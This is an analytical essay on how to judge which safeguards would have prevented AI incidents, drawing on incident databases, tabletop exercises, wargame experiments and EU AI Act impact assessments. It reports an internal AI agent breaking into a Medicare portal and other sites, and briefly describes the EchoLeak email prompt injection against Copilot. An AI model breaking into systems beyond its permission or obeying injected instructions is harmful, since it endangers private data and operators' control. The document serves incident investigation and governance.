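Before an incident, an auditor would have had to pick out one alarming file from many harmless ones, without knowing which to look for. People who know how the incident ended can easily believe that the auditor would have seen the danger. A fairer test is to mix the file with harmless ones, give them all to reviewers who don't know the outcome, and count how many reviewers notice the problem.

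Chockler and Halpern define a person's blame as their responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible, or should have thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

People who imagine how an accident could have been avoided also tend to change something a person did. They then recommend retraining or replacing people when changing the equipment or the organization might work better. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers at first mostly blamed the reactor's operators. In 1992 they gave much more weight to the reactor's design, including its control rods.

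Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues cite critics of the but-for test who make two similar complaints: investigators reduce a complicated event to a simple chain, and they treat any departure from procedure as the explanation. On the Piper Alpha oil platform, which exploded in 1988, maintenance supervisors were supposed to discuss unfinished jobs with the production operators at the end of a shift. The meeting clashed with the operators' own handover, so supervisors habitually left the paperwork on a desk, and on many days no explosion followed. The missing conversation may still have been a cause, but telling people to follow the procedure would not have removed the clash.

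Some accidents may happen without any safeguard failing, so there would be none to restore. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theory by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel in which ordinary variations in several activities combine to cause harm. For example, a plausible but wrong answer from an AI system could pass review, be published and inform a decision, with each step working as intended.

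Collections of incidents leave out a safeguard's successes, which is the most serious problem for anyone thinking of removing one. Suppose that developers with an audit attempt 300 dangerous releases and developers without one attempt 100, with no other checks in place. If the audit catches 60%, then 120 dangerous releases get through at the audited developers and 100 at the others. Someone who studies only these 220 incidents will not see the 180 releases that the audits stopped. They will find that 55% of the incidents happened despite an audit, and may conclude that audits are useless.

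Defenders of counterfactual analysis reply that industries such as aviation and gas supply can't wait for several disasters before they learn anything. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues accept the critics' complaints but blame the way investigators usually apply the method, without probabilities and considering only one explanation. The defense is convincing where a safeguard was missing and people understand how it works. But analyzing failures, however carefully, can't show how often an existing safeguard succeeds.

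Near misses fill part of this gap. The handbook defines a near miss as a disturbance that a system adapts to before anyone suffers injury or loss. A record of near misses shows which barriers held. Investigators can also ask how a near miss could have been worse, and which barrier was the last one left. But if the auditor stops a release, nobody learns whether the executive would have stopped it too, unless the executive also reviews the file without knowing the auditor's verdict.

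*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that mature high-risk industries routinely record near misses but that no widely adopted system does so for AI. Some AI incident databases accept events that almost caused harm, while the EU's definition of a serious incident generally requires actual harm. A regulator that counts only serious incidents will therefore learn much more about safeguards that failed than about those that worked.

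### A comparison of 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. They used a program to search each record for signs that the organization had done what three sets of rules require. One of the rules is Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release.

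Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of this monitoring in 77.1% of the incidents. They then compared the 24 incidents detected by the organizations' own monitoring with the 456 detected by outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators. They found at least partial compliance with Article 72 in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents and 5.3% of those detected by outsiders. They conclude that internal monitoring may be the most effective intervention available.

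The comparison is partly circular. According to the study's coding scheme, the program judged compliance with Article 72 from the way the incident was detected and from words about monitoring. An incident that internal monitoring detected was therefore more likely to count as evidence of monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but a significance test can't separate a real effect from one that the definition creates.

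They also point to a similar gap, 95.8% against 58.1%, under a second set of rules, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This is weaker support than it seems, because the two sets of rules probably share much of their evidence. The framework also has a monitoring item, and the study found continuous monitoring in 9.4% of incidents, or 45 of 480. The percentages for Article 72 also work out at 45 incidents, 21 detected internally and 24 externally.

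Coding by keyword causes further errors. A company may monitor its system carefully without any journalist mentioning it, and an article may mention monitoring only because there was none. Mumtaz and colleagues have not yet checked their program against expert judgment. It is safer to read the 77.1% as a lack of public evidence, though they describe it as non-compliance in parts of the paper.

Most of the organizations could not have broken Article 72. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, after many of the incidents, and its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply when the study came out in May 2026. Article 72 also doesn't cover lower-risk systems, but the comparison includes all 480 incidents.

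Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the 24 organizations may have been better run in other ways, and that problems companies find and fix privately rarely reach the database. Even without these problems, the study would show only an association between monitoring and compliance, and would not measure harm. A more useful comparison would measure how long each fault lasted and how many people it affected, using coders who don't know who detected the fault.

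Larger collections of incidents don't settle which safeguard would have made the difference. Popchanovska and colleagues analyzed 9,705 entries from three incident databases and classified the responses of organizations and others, such as restrictions, lawsuits and denials. They state that their data can't show whether any response was carried out as reported or reduced harm.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

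OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website is better documented than most AI incidents because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but there was no evidence that it saw patient records.

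| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

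*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were furious about the delay. According to *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and OpenAI's own account, the company found the breach while reviewing old runs after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating before sending the agencies a detailed account, and now says it should have shared its first findings sooner.

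A reporting deadline alone would have removed only part of OpenAI's delay. If OpenAI had faced one of the deadlines in the US state laws, with the clock starting on August 12, the news would have come 26 days earlier under the 72-hour deadline or 14 days earlier under the 15-day one. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI had documented the breach, which make up almost two-thirds of the delay. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, so a deadline depends on monitoring.

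A deadline on OpenAI would not have shortened the nine days the news took to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI had written to a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day. A rule naming a contact on duty around the clock might have saved some of that time.

The state laws would probably not have required a report of the Medicare breach. The published account mentions no death, injury or attempt by the agent to deceive OpenAI, so the breach doesn't seem to fit the laws' short list of grave events. Even if a report had been required, it would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, not the Australian government.

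An earlier report could not have prevented the break-in, which was already over. It could have let the agency repair the portal sooner, leaving less time in which someone else might have used the same flaw. How much the deadline matters therefore depends on which outcome is being measured, whether unauthorized access, the time the flaw stayed open, or the public's ability to hold OpenAI to account. A deadline could also have made OpenAI more careful beforehand, but that effect can't show up in an analysis that holds everything before the breach fixed.

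Several other missing safeguards would do better on the but-for test. The usual safeguards might have made the agent refuse to break in. Restricting the agent to a list of approved websites would have stopped it if the portal was not on the list. Live monitoring might have ended the run. If each safeguard alone would have prevented the breach, the absence of each has a responsibility of 1, and the incident gives no reason to prefer one safeguard over another.

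Repairing the flaw in the portal also seems to pass the but-for test, but this agent had already moved to a second target after failing to break into the first. If the portal had been secure, the agent might have tried a third. The repair would have prevented the break-in at the Medicare portal, but it might not have prevented one elsewhere. The institute's defenses worked, and they appear in the account only because the agent later succeeded against another target.

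OpenAI's records of its agents' runs did not stop the breach, but without them the August review would have had nothing to search, and Australia might never have learned what had happened.

### Records that investigators need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators need to explain such an event. They divide the causes into three groups: the way developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. To tell these apart, investigators need three kinds of record:

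- activity logs, with the instructions the agent received, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each;
- documentation of the system, including the exact version and a log of recent changes, and in serious cases access to the model itself;
- information about the agent's tools, such as what they allowed it to do, how it got access and what errors occurred.

One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information. The public record shows that Copilot's filters failed to stop such an email. It doesn't show whether the model treated the hidden instructions as the user's own, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Each failure would need a different fix, and the logs might show which one occurred. Even the model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it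 doesn't always match how the model reached its decision.

Change logs matter because changes can interact. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. The company later said that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together. An investigator who knew only about the latest change could not have discovered this.

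Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to contain basic facts and redacted logs, and developers to keep the complete records for investigators who ask for them. How long developers keep those records matters. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer if they violated its rules. If OpenAI had deleted its agents' runs after 30 days, the record of the Medicare breach would have been gone by August 12. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

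Their list is mainly about the agent. To judge a sign-off or an audit, investigators also need to know who approved the run, what that person had read and which safeguards were switched on. Sidhu and colleagues include approval steps, documented safeguards and changes made after release among the records worth preserving.

With all this, investigators of an AI incident could run the event again, which was impossible in Sun Prairie. They could give the same version of OpenAI's agent the same task on a copy of the unrepaired portal, a hundred times with the usual safeguards and a hundred times without. To learn how often the safeguards succeed in ordinary use, they would also need records of blocked attempts, including those that did no damage, like the agent's attempt on the health institute.

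## What can a tabletop exercise show about a missing safeguard?

In a tabletop exercise, people play assigned roles and talk through an invented crisis. A real incident happens once, with whatever safeguards are there at the time, but organizers can turn an exercise into an ablation by repeating it with another group after removing one power, document or channel of communication. They seldom do this, because they usually want to discover what a government or company lacks. Exercises run for that purpose produce good ideas about missing safeguards but can't measure how much difference any of them would make.

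### Two hours in an invented crisis

RAND, a US research institute, runs Day After AGI, a series of exercises about crises involving artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions with the same scenario. Ten to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor.

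In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. The players ask questions, argue about the options and agree on advice to the president. In the second turn, a week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through networks worldwide. The facilitator asks the players to reconsider their advice and, in some sessions, asks what could have prevented the crisis. Analysts compare the notes from all the sessions and list what the players lacked.

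The second turn of this scenario is the same whatever the players recommend in the first. Other exercises have referees, known as a white cell, who decide the results of each action and write the next turn to match.

The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, but if an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they asked for a better way to trace such attacks. Researchers could test how much that would help with an ablation, telling half of the groups in the first turn who was responsible and leaving the other half to guess.

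The four sessions can't serve as that test because all the groups began without the information, and the organizers made small changes to the scenario between sessions to sharpen the discussion. The groups also differed in experience. All 11 players in the fourth session were current or former government officials, compared with one of the 12 in the third. If those two groups had given different advice, nobody could have told whether the players or the scenario changes caused the difference.

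Other exercises in the series have the same limits. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus. Players wanted better biological surveillance and early warning above all. In the sessions described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Players' existing beliefs could easily outweigh the effect of one document or power, so a test needs enough groups for chance to spread those beliefs evenly.

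The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry for its first exercise on AI incidents. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, they spent four hours on a simulated attack involving an AI-enabled system. CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook for working together and test it in a second exercise. To find out what the playbook contributes, CISA could give it to only half of the groups in the second exercise. Comparing the first exercise with the second would not show this, because the second was meant for a different mix of organizations.

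### What officials lacked in three countries

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European arm developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, and published the results in July 2026. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safety constraints as open weights, meaning that anyone could download and run it. The government could no longer control the danger by putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer.

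The officials identified six priorities for preparation:

| What they lacked | What happened in the exercise |
|---|---|
| Agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis | They debated what they were facing instead of responding |
| Reviews of how exposed vital systems were to AI-enabled attacks | They couldn't decide what to protect first |
| Independent experts able to evaluate AI models | They couldn't judge the risk with confidence |
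| A plan for communicating in the crisis | They found specific advice to those most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence |
| International arrangements that start quickly | Negotiations were too slow |
| A regular flow of information from developers | They knew only what the developer chose to share |

The second turn takes away the government's leverage over the developer, as an ablation would, but it also makes the crisis worse by putting a second dangerous model in circulation. The officials had already spent a turn discussing the first model, and they may have been better prepared, more tired or more committed to their earlier advice. All three groups faced the two situations in the same order, so the exercise can't separate these effects from the loss of leverage.

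To isolate the effect of the government's leverage, the organizers could give every group the second model but vary who controls it. In half of the sessions the model would be open-weight, and in the other half a domestic company would run it on its own servers, where the government could order changes. The model's capabilities and the attacks would be the same in every session.

The table's right-hand column also needs careful interpretation. No group had agreed-upon thresholds, so the exercises can't show that thresholds would have ended the debate. Officials with thresholds might still have argued about whether the attacks met them. Giving only some groups a one-page document with thresholds would settle this at almost no extra cost per session.

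Some of the gaps may also come from the scenario. It gave ministers no trustworthy way to evaluate FlowGPT except the developer's own assessments, so they were bound to notice the lack of independent expertise. One of the organizers, the UK AI Security Institute, does this kind of independent evaluation for a government. The officials may still be right that their countries need such expertise, but the evidence would have to come from the actual state of their agencies.

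### Games built as experiments

Since the late 2010s, some military researchers have repeated the same wargame (an exercise about conflict) many times with one element changed.

*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a game for three players, each in charge of a fictional country for five rounds. Players negotiate, trade, threaten and attack each other over territory and resources, and two of the three have nuclear weapons. The designers wanted to know whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as those with a small explosive yield, make nuclear war more likely. In the control version, the only nuclear weapons were traditional ones, which destroy a wide area. In the treatment version, the nuclear powers also had a weapon that destroys a single map cell and another that disables infrastructure for one round. People were randomly assigned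 to a version, and fixed rules replaced referees.

Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, compare 210 control games with 216 treatment games in which players had tailored nuclear weapons. Players used nuclear weapons slightly more often in the treatment games, but the difference was not statistically significant. If players use nuclear weapons in half of the games, samples of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect.

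Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, also put the choice to people in a survey, using scenarios like those in the game. In the survey, the tailored weapons did make escalation significantly more likely. Goldblum and Reddie (2023) later wrote in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* that SIGNAL had given "some support" to the view that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely, which is a generous reading of the game results. The gap between survey and game matters for governance because asking officials in a questionnaire how they would manage without a safeguard would be much cheaper than running a game, but their answers might differ from what they would do in a game, let alone in a crisis.

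*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on the International Crisis Wargame, in which 580 people played in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power. The game varied whether a team had a cyberweapon that could cut off the enemy's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and whether it learned that the enemy had such a weapon against it. Random assignment to the four combinations made this a small factorial experiment. All teams faced an uprising in a border region in the first scenario, and the 97 teams that continued faced an invasion in the second.

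| | Cyberweapon and vulnerability | Cyberweapon only | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

Schneider and colleagues conclude that confidence in one's own cyberweapon is more dangerous than fear of the enemy's. The last row supports this, since all the nuclear use came from teams with the cyberweapon. About half of the teams had it, so chance would produce that result less than one time in a hundred. The evidence from the first row is much weaker, because chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The difference between 21% and 11% is only a few teams, so the game can't show whether a vulnerability restrains teams that have the cyberweapon.

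Participants may also act as if they still have a safeguard that an exercise has removed. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without the cyberweapon wrote it into their plans anyway, while 82% to 92% of the teams with it used it. Having the weapon therefore raised its use by less than 60 percentage points. If the weapon affects outcomes only through use, the measured effect is over 40% smaller than it would be if every team with the weapon used it and no team without it did. Detecting the smaller effect takes about three times as many teams. Officials in an exercise without a hotline to an AI developer might likewise assume that somebody would just phone.

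### Can a game stand in for a crisis?

Players know that nobody will die, lose an election or go to prison because of what they decide. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) accept that people who don't care about a game may choose almost at random, and that designers face trade-offs between realism, engagement and analytical value. They describe the International Crisis Wargame as favoring analytical value. It has no live opponent, and a team's choices in the first scenario don't affect the second. That makes the teams comparable, but it removes other people's reactions, which many safeguards depend on to work.

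Schneider and colleagues have some evidence that players pay attention. In an online session, 97.5% of participants answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of people who got the same material as a survey. But players who understand a scenario may still not behave as they would in a real situation.

A second worry, which Goldblum and Reddie point out, is that the referees (the "white cell") can steer the story, in the worst case toward a result that justifies the sponsor's program. SIGNAL's fixed rules prevent referees from treating one group differently from another, but the results still depend on the designers' assumptions. For example, a nuclear attack in SIGNAL sets a player back about as much as other military action, because the designers wanted players to create their own norms. The share of games in which players use nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence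 about real governments. The difference in that share between the two versions is more informative, provided that the rules don't favor one version.

RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), a commentary by the researcher Yuna Huh Wong, notes that organizers don't usually invite people hostile to the sponsor's idea, and that sponsors feel pressure to declare a game a success. Wong writes that "a wargame cannot prove your theory or concept" because too many things vary at once and the same players may produce a different result the next time. Goldblum and Reddie similarly criticize traditional games because organizers usually run them only once and without a control group.

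Wong still defends games, because a surprising result can count against a theory and because players run into problems that nobody had thought to study. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop crisis games for the Kennedy administration, observed that no analyst can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". Smith and colleagues make the same case for exercises on AGI, where nobody yet knows which factors matter.

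A tabletop exercise can show gaps in authority. The US think tank FDD (2026) describes an exercise in which NATO teams had trouble coordinating because government ministries worked in parallel rather than together. An incident database would be unlikely to contain this problem, and a statute would not reveal it. However, some teams took part remotely from different time zones, which FDD regards as realistic but which may have caused some of the trouble.

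The two sides are mostly defending different claims. If nobody at the table knows who may order a data center to disconnect, one session is enough to reveal the uncertainty, and a lawyer can then check the answer. Testing whether giving someone that power would shorten a crisis requires a control group, because that is a claim about an effect. Wong also warns that games don't produce complete lists of what an organization lacks, because each game follows only one path. Players who face a cooperative developer won't need a whistleblower channel, so its absence from their list is no reason to abolish it.

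### Testing a duty to notify

An exercise could test a single component, such as the duty to report a serious AI incident. *Red Kraken*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, already calls for exercises that vary warning time and private-sector cooperation, both of which a reporting duty is meant to change.

Suppose an AI developer's agent breaks into a government website. Six players in one room run the company, and six officials in another run the government's response. Ten minutes of play represent one day, so a session of two and a half hours covers 15 days. In half of the sessions, the briefing packets in both rooms include a page that gives a contact address and requires the company to report the break-in within 72 hours of discovering it, or 30 minutes of play. In the other half, the page gives the same address but makes reporting voluntary. Reddie and colleagues describe an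 earlier game on cyber conflict, with more than 250 players, that used four different briefing packets in much the same way.

Everything else has to stay fixed, so the organizers write the injects (the messages that move the story along) in advance and deliver them at the same minute in every session. The company sees an odd entry in its records on day 2, and an engineer works out what the agent did on day 4. The officials get a vague complaint from a user of the website on day 6 and a call from a journalist on day 11. Both rooms also hear about a harmless fault, so that a team doesn't look best just by shutting everything down at the first sign of trouble.

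The company's players must decide for themselves when to report. If the organizers delivered a report to the officials on day 7 in only one version, the duty to report would shorten detection only because the organizers had scripted it. A scripted report can still help test the narrower question of whether officials who hear earlier also act earlier. That exercise needs only the government room and half as many people.

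The organizers should fix the outcomes before the first session:

- Time to detection runs from the break-in until the officials' written record first states that an AI agent got into the website.
- Time to decision runs from the break-in until the officials order the website closed or repaired.

Both times are measured from the break-in. If the second were measured from detection, officials who heard early and sensibly waited for more facts would look slow. The analysis must also include sessions in which the officials never find out, with their times recorded as longer than 15 days. Leaving them out would hide the worst failures, which are probably more common without the duty. Time to decision is the better primary outcome because a fast report doesn't protect anyone unless someone acts on it. Unnecessary shutdowns should be a secondary outcome. The people scoring the records should not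 know which page the players had.

Each session counts as one observation, however many people are in it, because players in the same session influence each other. If times to decision typically vary by s days between sessions of the same version, and the duty shortens them by D days on average, the number of sessions needed for each version is roughly

16 × (s / D)²

Matching reduces this number. The organizers form pairs of sessions whose players have similar experience, then toss a coin to decide which session in each pair gets the duty. The table is based on two guesses, that s is three days and that matching removes half of the variation. The organizers should replace both with estimates from a few pilot sessions.

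| Reduction in time to decision | Total sessions without matching | Total sessions in matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 34 | 20 |
| 2.4 days | 52 | 30 |
| 1.5 days | 128 | 68 |

Thirty sessions with 12 players each would take 360 people. That is fewer people than the International Crisis Wargame had, but ten times as many sessions as RAND ran in Europe, and finding that many serving officials would be hard. Language models could play some of the roles cheaply, but Wolfe found in *Playing the Adversary* that an AI opponent in a NATO wargame was poor at modeling friction inside institutions, which is a large part of what this test has to measure.

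Players may also act as if the duty that the organizers removed still applied. A lawyer who works under California's law might advise reporting out of habit. Setting the exercise in an invented country helps only partly, since 59% of players in the International Crisis Wargame said they had thought of a real one. In the debrief, organizers should therefore ask the company's players why they reported. The main analysis should still keep every session in its assigned version, because dropping sessions with voluntary reports would make the companies in the version without the duty unrepresentative.

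The result would be more credible for the government room than for the company room, because officials would be doing something close to their own jobs, while the company's players would face no lawsuit, fine or fall in the share price. Those players might report more readily than a real company in both versions, so the test could overstate or understate how much the duty changes reporting. A regulator can also test the officials' side without a game. To look for delays like the one inside the Australian government after the Medicare breach, an agency could send a realistic test report to its own inbox without warning the staff who read it, and measure how long the report takes to reach someone with the authority to act.

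## Do regulatory impact assessments say which requirements matter?

Governments usually rely on a regulatory impact assessment, an official estimate of what the available options would cost and achieve, when they decide whether to adopt a safety rule. They seldom run a trial or an exercise first. Impact assessments often estimate what each requirement would cost, but they rarely estimate how much harm each one prevents. The European Union's AI Act is a useful case because the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, assessed the act at length when proposing it in 2021. In 2025 the Commission proposed removing or delaying parts of the act without a full assessment.

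### From a baseline to a preferred option

Officials begin with a baseline, which is what they expect to happen if the government does nothing new. They then draw up a few options, estimate the costs and benefits of each one against the baseline, and recommend one. In the notation used for the developer with four components, the net benefit of an option is

[H(baseline) − H(option)] − C(option)

where H is the expected harm and C is the cost, measured in the same units.

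To find out what each requirement in a package of five contributes, officials would need to assess at least five extra options, each with one requirement missing. They normally compare only a handful of options, which tend to differ in several ways at once.

Costs are easier than benefits to divide among requirements. An hour of paperwork costs a company about the same whether or not it also has an auditor, so officials can price each requirement and add up the results. They can't add up benefits this way when requirements interact.

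### The AI Act's price list

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) lists five options:

- Option 1 was a voluntary label for trustworthy AI.
- Option 2 was separate rules for particular sectors or uses.
- Option 3 was binding requirements for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants.
- Option 3+ was option 3 with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI.
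- Option 4 was binding requirements for all AI.

The Commission preferred option 3+. The options differ mainly in which systems they cover and whether the rules are binding. Only options 3 and 3+ differ by a single component, the voluntary codes. The Commission thought the codes could cost from nothing to more than €2 billion, depending on how many companies signed up and what the codes required. It described their benefit as greater trust in AI but gave no figure.

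The Commission estimated the cost of each of the five groups of binding requirements. It listed the tasks that a requirement creates, estimated how long they take, and multiplied the hours by a typical hourly wage in the information technology sector.

| Requirement | Estimated cost per AI system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of data | €2,763 | The supplier |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | The supplier |
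| Information for users | €3,627 | The supplier |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Only suppliers that don't follow normal business practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 a year | The company using the system |

The first three add up to about €10,800. The Commission expected suppliers to do roughly a third of this work anyway, so it estimated the added cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop. It put the total for all high-risk AI at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, not counting the cost of proving compliance.

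The table gives one figure for documentation and record-keeping together, so it can't show what a supplier would save by dropping only its logs. For companies that use AI systems, the Commission considered the cost of record-keeping negligible, because the supplier's software would create the logs automatically.

The Commission did not estimate how much harm any of the five groups of requirements would prevent. It cited a European Parliament study that predicted €294.9 billion of extra economic output by 2030, but from a common EU framework as a whole. It did explain the purpose of some duties. For example, it argued that better training data should reduce discrimination and that documentation should help authorities and courts establish whether a company broke the law. Documentation and investigation are complementary, since records help to enforce the law only if someone investigates. The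 Commission also rejected a few changes to single parts, such as having no public database of high-risk systems. Considering such changes is closer to an ablation, but the Commission assessed them by argument alone.

Even the costs were disputed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute whose study the Commission had used, replied that this figure was too high for most companies. It applied to a company that had to build a quality management system from nothing, which would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* that the Commission left some of the study's cost categories out of its own assessment. Estimates of the AI Act's cost for one product can therefore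 differ by a factor of 40, depending on which duties an analyst includes and what the company already does.

The UK government's *UK AI regulation impact assessment* (2023) similarly compares complete options. It concludes that the second option would produce better outcomes than the first and burden businesses much less than the third. The government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* acknowledges that most analyses of AI regulation concentrate on the cost of compliance, and calls this only a first step.

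### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, has been in force since July 27, 2026. The table compares the Commission's proposal with the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of companies to ensure that staff understand AI ("AI literacy") | Replace it with a duty of governments and the Commission to promote AI literacy | Companies must take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level |
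| Duty to register systems that a supplier has judged not to be high-risk | Remove it | Keep it, but ask for less information |
| Start of the rules for high-risk AI | Wait until technical standards are ready, but no later than December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The literacy and registration duties were kept in a weaker form. The registration duty applies when a supplier works in a high-risk field but decides that its system is exempt, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Registration makes that decision visible to authorities and the public. Without it, a supplier would still have to document its reasoning and hand it over on request, but an authority would have to know that the system existed before it could ask.

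The new deadlines postpone the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for products. The delay applies to the requirements for data, documentation, information, oversight and accuracy together, so any extra harm during that time couldn't be traced to the absence of any one requirement, such as logging or human oversight.

### What the Commission offered as evidence

The European Commission published a *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) instead of an impact assessment. The document covers the AI changes together with a larger set of changes to data and cybersecurity law. It estimates that the whole package would save businesses about €1.3 billion a year, plus a one-time saving of about €1 billion.

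*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission attributed up to €429.5 million of the yearly savings to the AI changes. The Commission estimated savings of €222.75 million for the literacy duty and €68 million to €204 million for the delay. For registration, it estimated €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total, according to *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026). These estimates are for the proposal, and the final law will presumably save less because it keeps weaker versions of the literacy and registration duties.

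The European Commission had estimated the effect of removing each duty separately, which the 2021 assessment had not done, but it estimated only the effect on costs, not on results. It called its amendments "optimising" changes that would deliver the same or better results for less money. It assumed that removing the duties would do no harm, whereas the SEC ran a pilot before repealing its short-sale rule.

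The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, objects that this is an analysis of savings, although the Commission described it as an analysis of costs and benefits. If companies stop registering exempt systems, authorities may have to spend more to find them. If governments take over promoting AI literacy, they will have to pay for it. Companies that had already prepared for the original deadline may have to adapt again. In its own handbook for assessments, the Commission warns officials to check that savings don't reduce a rule's benefits.

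The Commission did not carry out a full assessment because it considered the amendments technical and "not prone to multiple policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". The claim that the amendments are technical is disputed. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for a committee of the European Parliament, separates the administrative simplifications in the wider package from changes that alter safeguards. The EU's data protection authorities opposed both the removal of registration and the change to the literacy duty, while telecom companies supported both.

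The second reason looks weak in hindsight. On literacy and on registration, Parliament and the Council chose a version between the existing duty and the Commission's proposal, so there were at least three options to compare. But the lawmakers who kept the register had no estimate of its benefit either. They asserted, perhaps correctly, that registration remained "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

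The Commission's case for the delay is better. Technical standards were late, many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the rules required. A requirement may cost more and achieve less than planned when another part it depends on is missing, so it can make sense to wait. A rough estimate of the harm the rules would have prevented in those 16 months would still have helped lawmakers decide how long to wait.

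### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Commission had already faced complaints about an earlier package, Omnibus I, which cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their suppliers. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined the package together with proposals on farming and migrant smuggling. The Commission had skipped an impact assessment for all three, citing urgency.

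The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) found several procedural failures that together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had no definition of urgency, kept poor records of who had allowed the exemptions, and did not consult widely enough on Omnibus I and the farming proposal. Its departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on Omnibus I.

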